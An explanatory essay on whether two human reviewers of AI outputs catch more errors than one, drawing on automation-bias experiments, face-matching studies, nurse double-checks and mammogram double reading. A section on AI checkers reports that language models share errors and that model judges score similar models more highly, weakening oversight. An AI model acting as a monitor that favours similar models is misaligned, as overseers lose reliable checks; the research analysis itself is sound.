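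Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, 200 of them wrong. The figures in this example are illustrative, including the improvement from accountability, for which the experimental evidence is mixed.

| Arrangement | Chance that each reviewer passes a wrong output | ρ | Wrong outputs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.40 | n/a | 80 |
| One accountable owner | 0.30 | n/a | 60 |
| Two reviewers, unrelated errors | 0.40 | 0 | 32 |
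| Two reviewers, partly shared errors | 0.40 | 0.5 | 56 |
| Two reviewers who check less because they share the task | 0.50 | 0.5 | 75 |

Two reviewers make far fewer errors than one accountable owner when their errors are unrelated. When the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5, they make only four fewer. If sharing the task also makes each reviewer less careful, the owner makes fewer errors than the pair.

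The break-even points show how much more careless each reviewer can become before the pair loses its advantage. At ρ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to 0.5*p*² + 0.5*p*. Setting this equal to 0.40, the single reviewer's error rate, gives a *p* of about 0.52, so the pair outperforms an ordinary single reviewer until each member misses about 52% of wrong outputs instead of 40%. Setting it equal to the accountable owner's 0.30 gives about 0.42, so the pair loses its advantage over the owner if each member misses only about four more of the 200 wrong outputs.

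The comparison is just as sensitive to how much accountability helps. If accountability improved the owner only to 0.35, she would pass 70 wrong outputs, and the pair could worsen to about 0.47 before doing worse than she did.

Gorbett and colleagues note that, however correlated two checkers' errors are, the number of wrong outputs both pass cannot exceed the number the more accurate checker would pass alone. A second reviewer can therefore increase errors only by changing how someone else behaves, for example by making the first reviewer less careful.

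### The price of requiring agreement

A second reviewer also adds another chance to reject a correct output. Suppose each reviewer independently rejects 5% of the 9,800 correct outputs. A single reviewer would reject 490. If both must approve, each correct output has a 0.95 × 0.95 chance of passing, so about 955 would be rejected. In a shop where the system flags suspected thieves, these would be real thieves whom the guards let go.

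That figure assumes that the reviewers' wrong rejections are unrelated. If these too have a correlation of 0.5, the total is only about 723, because the reviewers often reject the same correct outputs. Correlation makes the pair worse at stopping wrong outputs but better at letting correct ones through. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) prove more generally that shared errors do harm when damage occurs only if everyone is wrong, and help when one mistake is enough to cause it.

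Having both reviewers check everything also doubles the workload, from 10,000 reviews to 20,000. Sending the second reviewer only what the first has passed would save just 610 reviews in this example.

With both correlations at 0.5, adding the second reviewer stops 24 more wrong outputs but causes 233 more wrong rejections, or about ten for each error prevented. Even ignoring labour costs, the second review is worthwhile only if acting on a wrong output is at least about ten times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. Humiliating an innocent customer may well be ten times as harmful as losing a bottle of gin, but it is not obvious that wrongly granting a loan is ten times as harmful as wrongly refusing one.

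This ratio depends heavily on how accurate the AI system is. If 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs were wrong instead of 200, the second reviewer would stop 120 more errors and wrongly reject 214 more correct outputs, fewer than two for each error stopped. Double verification is therefore easier to justify for an unreliable system than for a very accurate one, although fixing the system might be cheaper.

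### Why two people make the same mistakes

Reviewers' errors can be correlated even if the reviewers never speak to each other, because some wrong outputs are harder to spot than others. Suppose that 100 of the 200 wrong matches show people who look little alike, and each guard passes 10% of these. The other 100 show near-doubles, and each guard passes 70%. Each guard still passes 40% overall. If the guards work separately, both will pass about one of the easy cases and 49 of the hard ones, for a total of 50 instead of the 32 expected if all the wrong matches were equally hard to spot. That corresponds to a ρ of 0.375. A rule against conferring cannot remove this part of the correlation, though better photographs might.

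Showing both reviewers the same AI output can raise ρ further. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, found that people who took advice from an AI became more accurate individually but also gave more similar answers, losing some of the knowledge that they had and the AI lacked. In simulations based on these experiments, groups with AI advice were far less effective than groups without it. These groups pooled their judgements rather than requiring two people to agree, but the loss of independent knowledge would weaken both arrangements. Personalising the advice helped in the simulations. A bank could try something similar by having one loan officer judge the file before seeing the recommendation.

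Training has a less predictable effect. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments in which 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. In the first, AI assistance during training made the novices more accurate but was associated with more shared errors than assistance during the diagnostic task. In the second, novices who had AI help with earlier cases later made fewer shared errors when they worked without it. Two reviewers who learned from the same AI system may therefore share its blind spots, but this seems to depend on when they used it.

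Missing evidence and time pressure can also lead both reviewers to make the same mistake. If an applicant's file omits a debt, neither loan officer can take it into account. If both officers have two minutes per file, they may both skip the bank statements.

Copying is a more direct cause of shared mistakes. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) points out that a public record of two people's decisions can hide whether they made the same mistake separately or one copied the other. An organisation can tell which happened by storing each person's first judgement and recording when each saw the other's. The distinction matters because forbidding reviewers to confer would reduce copying but would not help if the same photograph misled them both.

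Engineers who assess nuclear plants have long allowed for this kind of dependence. A 1983 handbook gives five levels of dependence between successive human actions, and its "high" level is equivalent to the ρ of 0.5 in the worked example. But Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that the handbook's values had no documented technical basis. Their preliminary estimates for eight pairs of actions range from 20% to 100%. Each estimate is based on only one or two cases in which both actions failed, and the same student performed both actions, so the range is weak evidence about two separate people.

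A correlation of 0.5 may be too high for people who judge separately. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, cites 2014 research that found a correlation of about 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors. At ρ = 0.2, the pair in the worked example would pass about 42 wrong outputs and clearly outperform the accountable owner. However, those forecasters were not all checking the same AI output, so the errors of reviewers under Article 14(5) could well be more correlated.

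### Sagan's argument against adding more people

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra safeguards can make a system less safe. He was writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites, and he described three ways adding guards could backfire.

Adding safeguards can introduce a common-mode error, a single fault that defeats every safeguard at once. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, retells Sagan's example of an aircraft with extra engines. More engines reduce the chance that none will work but increase the chance that one will catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, each guard added at a nuclear site might secretly be working for the attackers. This danger applies less to double verification, because a dishonest reviewer cannot approve an output alone.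 Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replies to Sagan that a larger guard force makes it possible to require two people for critical tasks.

Sagan's second mechanism is social shirking, or social loafing, in which people do less because they expect others to do the job. Bunn describes the model Sagan used to illustrate it. A lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. A second guard still helps if the guards' failures are unrelated. Each is then 60% effective, but both fail only 16% of the time, so the pair is 84% effective. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, both fail 28% of the time, and the pair is slightly worse than one guard alone. With these numbers, neither shirking nor correlation would make the pair worse than one guard without the other.

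The third mechanism is overcompensation, which means taking more risks because the system seems safer. A shop that introduces double verification might loosen its matching threshold to catch more thieves. If that raised the number of wrong alerts from 200 to 300, a pair of reviewers with *p* = 0.40 and ρ = 0.5 would pass 84 of them, compared with the 80 a single reviewer passed before the change. More innocent customers would be thrown out even though both reviewers were as careful as before.

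Bunn accepts Sagan's warning but argues that it doesn't prove more guards would reduce security. Nobody had public data on how strong these effects were, and the result depends on the assumed numbers. If each extra guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, total effectiveness rises well above the peak in Sagan's model and never collapses. Extra guards could even make each guard more effective, since guards who expect to lose a fight may run away. Similarly, a junior reviewer might become more willing to reject an alert when a colleague also has doubts.

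In Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation, common-mode errors made security worse, and shirking wasted guards and worsened the damage. Overcompensation alone did not make the system backfire. But the simulation relies mostly on Sagan's assumptions, so it tests whether his argument is consistent, not whether guards behave that way.

Real failures are hard to interpret too. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because switches were installed upside down, although more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem. They may have relied on one another, but they may also have worked from the same misleading documents, which a smaller team would have used too. Watson and Sides report that high-hazard industries trust two-person checks despite a lack of evidence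 that they work. Only measurements of pairs at work can show whether sharing a task raises *p* by 0.02 or by 0.10, and in the worked example that difference determines whether the pair or the owner does better.

### Using a second AI as the checker

A second AI model would be much cheaper than a second employee. It cannot replace either of the two people whom Article 14(5) requires, but a bank could use one to check loan recommendations, and the same formula applies.

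Different language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found the same trend, and that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

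Adding more models helps less than it seems because their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation, ρ, was 0.39. A standard formula, *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ), gives the number of independent votes that *k* models are worth. The nine models were worth about 2.2, and no number of extra models with the same correlation could raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent models would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

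Kohli estimates that panels of people contain roughly twice as many independent votes. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the majority human answer was treated as the correct one. Still, the estimate gives some support to the EU's insistence on human reviewers.

Buying the second model from another company does not reliably reduce shared errors. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families instead of the same one, the error correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 in one version of their test, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, that share rose slightly. The reason, according to the formula, is that a less correlated checker may be no better if it makes more mistakes of its own. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different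 kind of AI judge.

Better models do not remove the problem either. Beaumaster and Schrater had three copies of a model infer what a teammate in a game was doing. Moving from GPT-5.4-mini to Claude Opus 5.5 cut the error rate from 32% to 11%, but the chance that all three copies were wrong fell only from 16% to 9%. The share of one copy's errors that all three made therefore rose from about half to about four in five. A second copy of the stronger model would catch few of its mistakes.

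AI reviewers do not always make the same errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested how well Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 could check whether AI agents had met a list of requirements. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. The models differed in strictness, and on coding tasks GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as compulsory. A strict checker can catch errors that a lenient one misses, but it will also reject more correct outputs.

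Because the results vary so much by task, a bank should measure the overlap on its own cases. It could run both models on past loans with known outcomes and count the bad loans that both would have approved. Where outcomes are unknown, Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But this test cannot detect a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

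## Experiments with two people monitoring one automated system

In the most direct test, adding a second person did not significantly reduce automation errors. Skitka reused her simulated flying task, which included a fallible automated aid. Of 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 in pairs.

One member of each pair was the pilot and the other the co-pilot. Skitka told both that they were responsible for monitoring the instruments, but only the pilot steered and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot also worked through 75 two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for the navigation and radio work of a real co-pilot. Over four trials the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong recommendations, so every crew had six chances to make each kind of error.

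Skitka also varied the training and the "Verify" prompt in this experiment. Participants averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors across all conditions, and the second person made no significant difference to either number. Only the lesson about the two kinds of error helped, and it reduced only commission errors. A lesson is much cheaper than a second employee, but the students started flying soon after theirs, so the experiment can't show whether it would still have worked a month later.

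Skitka had reason to expect either result. People often do familiar tasks better in company, but they may also put in less effort, which is known as social loafing. In an earlier experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. Both effects could have occurred in Skitka's crews and cancelled out. She recorded how each crew responded but not how often each student looked at the instruments, so her data don't show whether this happened.

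### How much the crew experiment rules out

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the journal version of the study, concludes that teams and individuals were "equally likely" to make both kinds of error. A sample of 48 pairs and 48 individuals is too small to establish this. Scores varied so widely that if a second person prevented half a commission error per session on average, the study would have had only about a one in four chance of finding a significant difference.

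The experiment is evidence against a large benefit. If a lone student follows 3.25 of the six wrong recommendations on average, a pair would follow only about 1.8, provided the co-pilot checked each one separately, was equally likely to be fooled and could veto it. A difference that large would very probably have been statistically significant, so Skitka's pairs evidently did much worse than two independent checkers could.

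The set-up partly explains this. A gauge stayed in the red for only ten seconds, during which a co-pilot busy with arithmetic had to notice it and alert the pilot. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, the pilot could press the button before the co-pilot had looked up. Article 14(5) forbids acting before both people have confirmed the output, so the crew experiment tested shared monitoring rather than double verification.

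NASA's Ames Research Center ran a parallel study with professional pilots flying in crews of two, who were still prone to automation bias. After a false warning of an engine fire, some "remembered" supporting cues that had not been there. No pilots flew alone for comparison, as Skitka notes, so the study does not show whether crews make fewer of these errors than a single pilot would.

### Measuring social loafing

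In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured how much each person checked, to find out whether people loaf when they share a monitoring task. The 36 participants, nearly all students, worked in a simulated control room of a chemical plant. An automated system reported the state of a reaction chamber and proposed an action, and participants could verify the report by clicking on two raw readings, such as temperature and pressure. At the same time, they had to do mental arithmetic and change the coolant in two tanks.

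Some participants were solely responsible for monitoring the system. The researchers told others that a partner at the next desk was monitoring the same system and that only the team's result would count. A partition separated the desks, and the researchers did not allow talking.

People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 reports. Those who thought they had a partner checked 85, about a quarter fewer. Over the 48 minutes, the rate of checking rose slightly among people working alone and fell slightly among those with a partner. When the researchers counted a report as checked if either partner had checked it, pairs reached 125, not significantly more than the 112 for one person.

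The joint-error formula helps to show why adding a second person helped less than expected. People working alone skipped 22% of the reports. If two people each skipped 22% independently, both would skip the same report only about 5% of the time, and the pair would check 137 reports. But people with partners skipped 41%, and at that rate two independent checkers would cover about 120. The actual pairs covered slightly more than that, so the shortfall came from each partner checking less, rather than from both tending to skip the same reports.

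Cymek and colleagues conclude that social loafing can fully cancel the benefit of a second person. But in their data, pairs checked an average of 13 more reports than individuals did, and an experiment with 36 people could easily miss a real gain that small. The automation never failed during the experiment, so the result covers only how often people checked, not how many errors they caught.

Cymek's follow-up, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), did include failures. In its two experiments, people who shared the monitoring and expected to be evaluated only as a team made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, two such people performed no better than one person working alone.

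Another group also worked in pairs but expected feedback on their individual performance after the experiment. Each of them checked about as much as a person working alone and found about as many failures, so these pairs did better than individuals.

An employer could copy this fairly easily, because the logs that the EU AI Act requires already distinguish between the two reviewers. To give useful feedback, it would also need cases with known answers, such as planted false matches.

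### Two separate inspections

In double verification, two people can work one after the other instead of watching the same screen at once, and the employer can hide the first person's answer from the second. Cymek (2024) tested this in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, using images that imitated breast X-rays. Participants looked for the letter E in visual noise and had to ignore the letter F. Only 32 of the 320 images contained an E, and a coloured frame warned participants when they were taking too long.

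In the first experiment, 60 people worked alone, as the first of two inspectors, or as the second. The second inspectors could not see what the first had marked. In the second experiment, 57 people had the same three roles, but the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. Cymek had scripted these marks. They were all correct for the first 240 images and then stopped, as if the partner had become tired. The figures for targets found in that experiment come from the last 80 images.

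| Second inspector's view | Targets found by one person | Targets found by a pair | False alarms, one person | False alarms, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First inspector's marks hidden | 39.8% | 70.9% | 1.60 | 3.00 |
| Marks visible | 35.7% | 67.3% | 1.58 | 4.28 |

Pairs did clearly better than people working alone in both experiments. When the marks were hidden, neither inspector in a pair searched for less time or over a smaller area than people working alone. The two inspectors' misses were also almost unrelated. Their individual results imply an error correlation (ρ) of about 0.07, far below the 0.5 in the previous section's worked example.

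With the marks hidden, each pair found about 11 more targets than one person and raised only 1.4 more false alarms. This is the best evidence here that two separate checks can work, because a target got through only if both people missed it, as a wrong output would under double verification.

A second checker would probably help less with comparing faces. Participants in the experiment almost never confused an E with an F. They missed targets mainly because they didn't notice them, which is partly a matter of luck, so a second inspector may well notice a target the first one missed. But when two strangers look very similar, both guards can study the faces carefully and still be wrong.

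The pairs also spent about 15 seconds on each image, compared with 8 for one person. Some of their advantage may come from the extra time rather than the second person. Cymek did not test one person with twice as much time, a comparison an employer would want before hiring a second reviewer.

Hiding the first inspector's marks made little difference to what pairs found, and Cymek sees no obvious advantage in either hiding or showing them. Second inspectors who saw the marks spent less time on each image than first inspectors did (7.0 seconds compared with 8.9), but not significantly less than people working alone. First inspectors may have tried harder because they knew a partner would see their work.

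Cymek had found a stronger effect in earlier experiments with Manzey, in which participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second inspectors who saw the verdicts of a highly reliable partner checked substantially less, but did not put the time they saved into their other work. Those who could not see the verdicts did not reduce their effort. Pairs in both versions still found more defects than people working alone.

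Neither set of results is a good reason to let a second guard see the first guard's answer. In the experiment with visible marks, the scripted partner sometimes missed a target but never marked something harmless, so the experiment could not show whether second inspectors would approve a colleague's false alarm. Approving a false alarm is the danger with double verification, where the first reviewer may have confirmed a wrong match.

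### When the partner is a machine

A person who reviews an AI's output is in a sense already a second checker, because a machine has examined the case first. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The others believed a robot arm had inspected the boards first, and they saw red marks around the defects it had supposedly found. The marks were correct and complete for the first three-quarters of the session, but five defects in the last quarter were left unmarked.

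Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and those working with the robot found 3.3. Both groups searched about the same area of the boards for about the same time, and both said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot looked at the boards without really taking in what they saw.

If so, an employer could not detect the problem by recording how long reviewers look at each case, because a guard might keep looking at two faces for ten seconds every time but stop comparing them. Planted errors would reveal this, because they test what the guard notices.

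The evidence for the social loafing explanation is fairly weak. The difference in defects found was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which the researchers used because they had predicted the direction of the difference. The experiment also does not show that loafing caused the difference, because the students had just watched the robot mark every defect for most of the session and may have come to trust it. A group with an equally reliable human partner would have helped to show whether working with a machine matters.

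### Comparing faces after an algorithm

In the inspection experiments, people had to find something that nobody had pointed out, but a guard who receives an alert judges a match that the system has already proposed. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), 376 volunteers rated how similar the faces in each pair were. Some saw a label giving an earlier decision on whether the two faces belonged to the same person, and others saw no label. The labels influenced the volunteers' judgements, and it did not matter whether the researchers attributed the decision to a computer or to a human.

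The source did not matter, so under double verification, a second guard who sees the alert and then learns that a colleague has approved it is influenced twice in the same direction. Hiding the colleague's answer removes only the second influence.

Telling people to ignore an algorithm doesn't stop it from influencing them. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an early experiment with an invented algorithm that was right about 60% of the face pairs, wrong about 20% and undecided about the rest. People were more accurate when the algorithm's label was right and less accurate when it was wrong, even though they had been told to disregard it. In the paper's own experiment, people relied on the algorithm more when they were short of time.

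Poor images have a similar effect. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* found that people relied more on an algorithm's "same person" or "different people" judgment when the faces were masked. A blurred CCTV still or a hat might also increase this reliance.

These findings also help explain how an alert affects the correlation between the guards' errors. Every false match that reaches the guards comes with the same message, that the two faces match. If that message made each guard slightly more likely to approve every false match, their individual error rates would rise, but their errors would not necessarily become more correlated. If it influences both guards mainly when the image is poor, they will tend to approve the same false matches, and a second guard will help least with customers whose images are poor.

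### Rare mistakes and the gain from a second judgement

Most face-matching experiments make the task easier than it is in practice, because half of the pairs show different people. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* cites work by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed about 25% of mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched and nearly 50% when only a tenth were. Other researchers have found the same tendency among professionals.

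If two reviewers' errors were unrelated, a pair would approve about 6 of every 100 false matches at the lower miss rate and about 25 at the higher one. Improving the algorithm can therefore reduce the number of false matches but increase the share that reviewers miss, because they almost never see one.

Reviewing in sequence could make this worse for the second person. Suppose 10 of 100 alerts are wrong, and the first guard rejects five of those and none of the correct ones. The second guard receives only the 95 approved alerts, of which five are wrong. Wrong alerts are about half as common for her as for her colleague, so she may miss a larger share of them even if she is equally skilled and doesn't know his reasons. Sending her some of the rejected alerts would also help with this.

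The title of the same paper indicates that an algorithm can help people with rare mismatches as well as bias them. A warning that two faces belong to different people might make a border officer look again at a passport. But the guards in the shop see only the cases that the algorithm labels as matches, so they never get this warning, only a label that can mislead them.

The choice of reviewers may matter as much as their number. According to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, the average person gets 10–30% of unfamiliar face comparisons wrong, depending on the test, but some people are nearly perfect and others barely do better than guessing. Suppose two average guards each approve 20% of false matches and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. Together they would approve about 7%. One reviewer who approved only 5% would do better than the pair, with half the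 labour.

A shop may not have a skilled reviewer on every shift, and a test with clear photographs might not identify the guard who is best at comparing a moving customer with a CCTV still. Two good reviewers would be better than one. But if the shop picks whoever is free as the second reviewer, its decisions may be worse than if its best reviewer made them alone, given enough time.

### A second person or accountability?

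The research group that ran the crew experiment also ran the better-known experiment on accountability, in which students made fewer automation errors if they had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy. Both experiments used students, a simulated flying task and a fallible automated aid. Accountability had a significant effect and adding a second person did not, but these results alone do not establish that one accountable person is better than two people who share the work.

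The comparison cannot support that conclusion. Different students took part in the two experiments, and they were not randomly assigned to have either a partner or an interview about their performance. A significant result in one experiment and a non-significant result in the other also don't show that the two effects differ. Suppose accountability prevented 0.9 errors per session and a second person prevented 0.4, each with a margin of error of 0.75. Only the effect of accountability would be significant. But the difference between the effects would be 0.5 with a margin of error of about 1.1, so the second person might be just as useful.

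Neither experiment closely matches the legal rule it might seem to support. The accountable students did their own checking, unlike a bank executive. The co-pilots had no veto and did not have to confirm anything.

A fair test would compare people working alone with people working in pairs, and hold half of each group accountable for their own checking. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* comes close, but it had no group that worked alone and expected feedback.

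A lone person given feedback would be the closest match to a single accountable owner. Feedback raised the effort of people in pairs to roughly the level of people working alone, but it might also have made a lone person check more carefully than usual. One accountable person might then have found as many failures as an accountable pair, with half the staff. If people working alone were already checking as carefully as they could, the accountable pair would still have found more failures.

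## Double checks in hospitals: drugs and mammograms

Hospitals have used double checks for decades. On many wards two nurses check a drug before a patient receives it, and in many breast screening programmes two radiologists read each mammogram. Researchers have struggled to show that the second nurse prevents errors, but the second radiologist regularly finds cancers that the first one missed.

### How two nurses check a dose

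Suppose a doctor prescribes 180 mg of paracetamol for a small child. The ward usually stocks a syrup with 24 mg per millilitre, so the nurse draws up 7.5 ml. But today's bottle has 50 mg per millilitre, so her syringe contains 375 mg, about twice the prescribed dose.

A nurse draws up a dose and asks a colleague to check it. If she says "7.5 ml of paracetamol for bed four", the colleague may look at the syringe, see 7.5 ml and sign the chart. Researchers call this a primed check, because the first nurse has told the second what to expect. In an independent check, the colleague reads the prescription and the label herself, works out that the dose should be 3.6 ml, and only then looks at the syringe.

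Nurses also have to confirm things like the patient's identity and the speed of an injection. Hospitals differ in which drugs two people must check. In *A national survey of inpatient medication systems in English NHS hospitals*, 97% of the hospitals that answered required a double check for chemotherapy by injection or drip, 85% for intravenous drugs in general and 83% for children's doses.

### Does the second nurse prevent errors?

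The largest trial, published in 1992, took place on three wards of an Australian geriatric unit. Kruse and colleagues had two of the wards switch between single and double checking, while the third always used two nurses. Over 46 weeks and 129,234 doses, they recorded 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one nurse checking and 2.12 with two. They questioned whether such a small difference mattered clinically, according to Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018), in *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*.

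The second nurse prevented about one recorded error per 1,160 doses. But Kruse and colleagues found errors by reading charts and incident reports, which miss most of them. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* (Eze, Marufu and colleagues, 2025) reports that when observers watched nurses in two other Australian hospitals, 30.2% of doses had at least one error, often a wrong time or a wrong drip rate. The trial therefore shows that recorded errors fell by about 29%, but nobody knows whether unrecorded errors fell by as much.

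In 2019 Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies, including the 1992 trial, and found insufficient evidence that double checking reduces errors or harm. Zhao, Liu and colleagues point out in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (2026) that only three of the 13 were of good quality. One of these found significantly fewer errors with double checking, one found no significant difference, and one measured only how often nurses followed the rule.

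The study without a significant difference still offers some support for double checks. Douglass and colleagues (2018) planted two errors in a simulated emergency, a wrong dose and a wrong drug, and randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to a drug that required a double check or one that did not. A third of the double-checking pairs caught the wrong dose, compared with 9% of the other pairs. All the double-checking pairs caught the wrong drug, compared with 54% of the others. These figures are very uncertain because there were so few pairs. The two groups also handled different drugs, so some nurses may have been more careful with insulin than with a sedative. Within the double-checking group, nurses found the wrong dose more often when the check was independent than when it was primed.

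The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit, responded to the review by Koyama and colleagues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. ISMP agreed that good studies were scarce but defended the judicious use of independent checks. The reply is reasonable if hospitals actually carry out independent checks.

Nurses at one children's hospital in Australia almost never double-checked drugs independently. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) sent observers to nine wards to watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses and record how they checked each one. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observed doses with the patients' records to find errors.

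| How nurses checked the 3,563 doses that required two people | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

For these doses, double checking made no significant difference to errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so primed checks may still have a moderate benefit. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to judge their effect.

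The hospital left double checking optional for another 1,577 doses, and nurses asked for a second person in about a quarter of these cases. When they did, the odds of an error were significantly lower, by 29%, and the errors that did occur were potentially less serious. This may be because a nurse who asks for help has a particular doubt, so her colleague knows what to look at. But the nurses chose when to ask, and according to Zhao and colleagues, they did so more often when they were not doing several tasks at once. A nurse who can concentrate probably makes fewer errors anyway. Westbrook and colleagues adjusted their results for other differences between the doses, but only an experiment could rule out that better concentration explains the lower odds.

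Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. If double checks prevented errors only at the rate in the 1992 trial, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of checking. The true figure is probably lower, because many errors went undetected in that trial, but a hospital could still ask whether an extra pharmacist would prevent more errors.

### Why nurses skip or shorten the check

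Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of whether nurses follow the double-check rule and how to get them to. Most of the obstacles they found were working conditions. In a British survey of 48 children's nurses, 85% named interruptions as a barrier, 83% named staff shortages and workload, and 65% said a second nurse was often unavailable. Newly qualified nurses in Australia double-checked 97% of the relevant drugs in the medicine room, where colleagues were already present, but only 80% at the bedside.

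Nurses also decide which doses to double-check. They are more likely to ask for a check if a drug seems dangerous, the calculation is hard or they have little confidence in their colleagues, and less likely if they know the drug or the patient well. Being selective makes sense when time is short, but familiarity misled the nurse with the paracetamol syrup.

Nurses seem to skip the double check most often where a second person's thinking is most needed. Observers at a British children's hospital found that for 11 of 15 steps, nurses double-checked at least 90% of the time, but they independently checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time. Redoing a calculation takes more thought than confirming the name on a wristband, which a second nurse can do in seconds.

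Some double checks are little more than a signature. Eze and colleagues describe a study of three South African intensive care units in which nurses carried a drug's label away from the bedside and asked colleagues to sign it, which they did without looking at the drug, the chart or the patient. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation for hospital staff, the typical participant performed one of the seven parts of a double check.

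Junior nurses are also reluctant to challenge senior ones, according to Zhao and colleagues, and some struggle to find a colleague they feel able to approach. A junior nurse who recalculates the dose and gets 3.6 ml still has to tell a more experienced colleague that the dose in the syringe is wrong.

Nurses nevertheless believe in double checking. Schwappach and colleagues surveyed 274 cancer nurses in three Swiss hospitals, and 92% thought the extra safety justified the resources. Yet 28% agreed that double checking was often a superficial routine, and 45% said that two people sometimes made the same mistake. Almost half thought double checking meant sharing responsibility. While 30% said some colleagues relied too much on the second person, only 15% said they did so themselves. These answers are consistent with social loafing, but a survey cannot measure how much less carefully people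 check when someone else is checking too.

The same researchers cite a hospital that gave up double checking. Its nurses strongly opposed the change beforehand, but a year and a half later they welcomed it and felt that checking alone made them more accountable. This supports the psychological claim behind the single-owner model, but it doesn't show that the nurses made fewer errors. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* (Semple and Roughead, 2009) describes a hospital that had four reported errors before switching to single checking and five afterwards, far too few to show a difference.

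To improve compliance, hospitals have tried training, visual reminders, feedback and barcode systems that record who checked what. Zhao and colleagues report that these helped, although few researchers have evaluated them well. Some barcode systems can complete five of seven checking steps by comparing the scanned drug and wristband with the patient's record, which could leave nurses more time for the steps that require thought. Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring independent checks mainly in high-risk situations and providing the staff to do them. A hospital that counts only signatures could reach full compliance without making the checks more independent.

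### How two radiologists read a mammogram

Screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In double reading, two radiologists examine the same images, and each decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, some programmes recall her. Others ask a third radiologist to decide (arbitration) or have the two readers discuss the case until they reach a consensus.

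A region in the south of the Netherlands has two radiologists read each mammogram and recalls every woman whom either wants to recall. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 screening examinations there, in which neither radiologist knew the other's decision. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer. The second reading raised the detection rate from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 women and the recall rate from 3.0% to 3.6%.

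The second readers recalled between six and seven healthy women for each extra cancer they found, compared with fewer than four for each cancer the first readers found. The extra cancers were also more often slow-growing types, some of which might never have harmed the woman. Coolen and colleagues also cannot be sure that the first readers would have worked the same way without a second reader to catch what they missed.

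Another 168 women had cancers that neither radiologist had flagged, nearly all of which were found between screening rounds. Including these, the first readers found 71% of all cancers, but the second readers found only 33% of those the first had missed. If both were equally skilled, this implies a correlation of about 0.5 between their errors.

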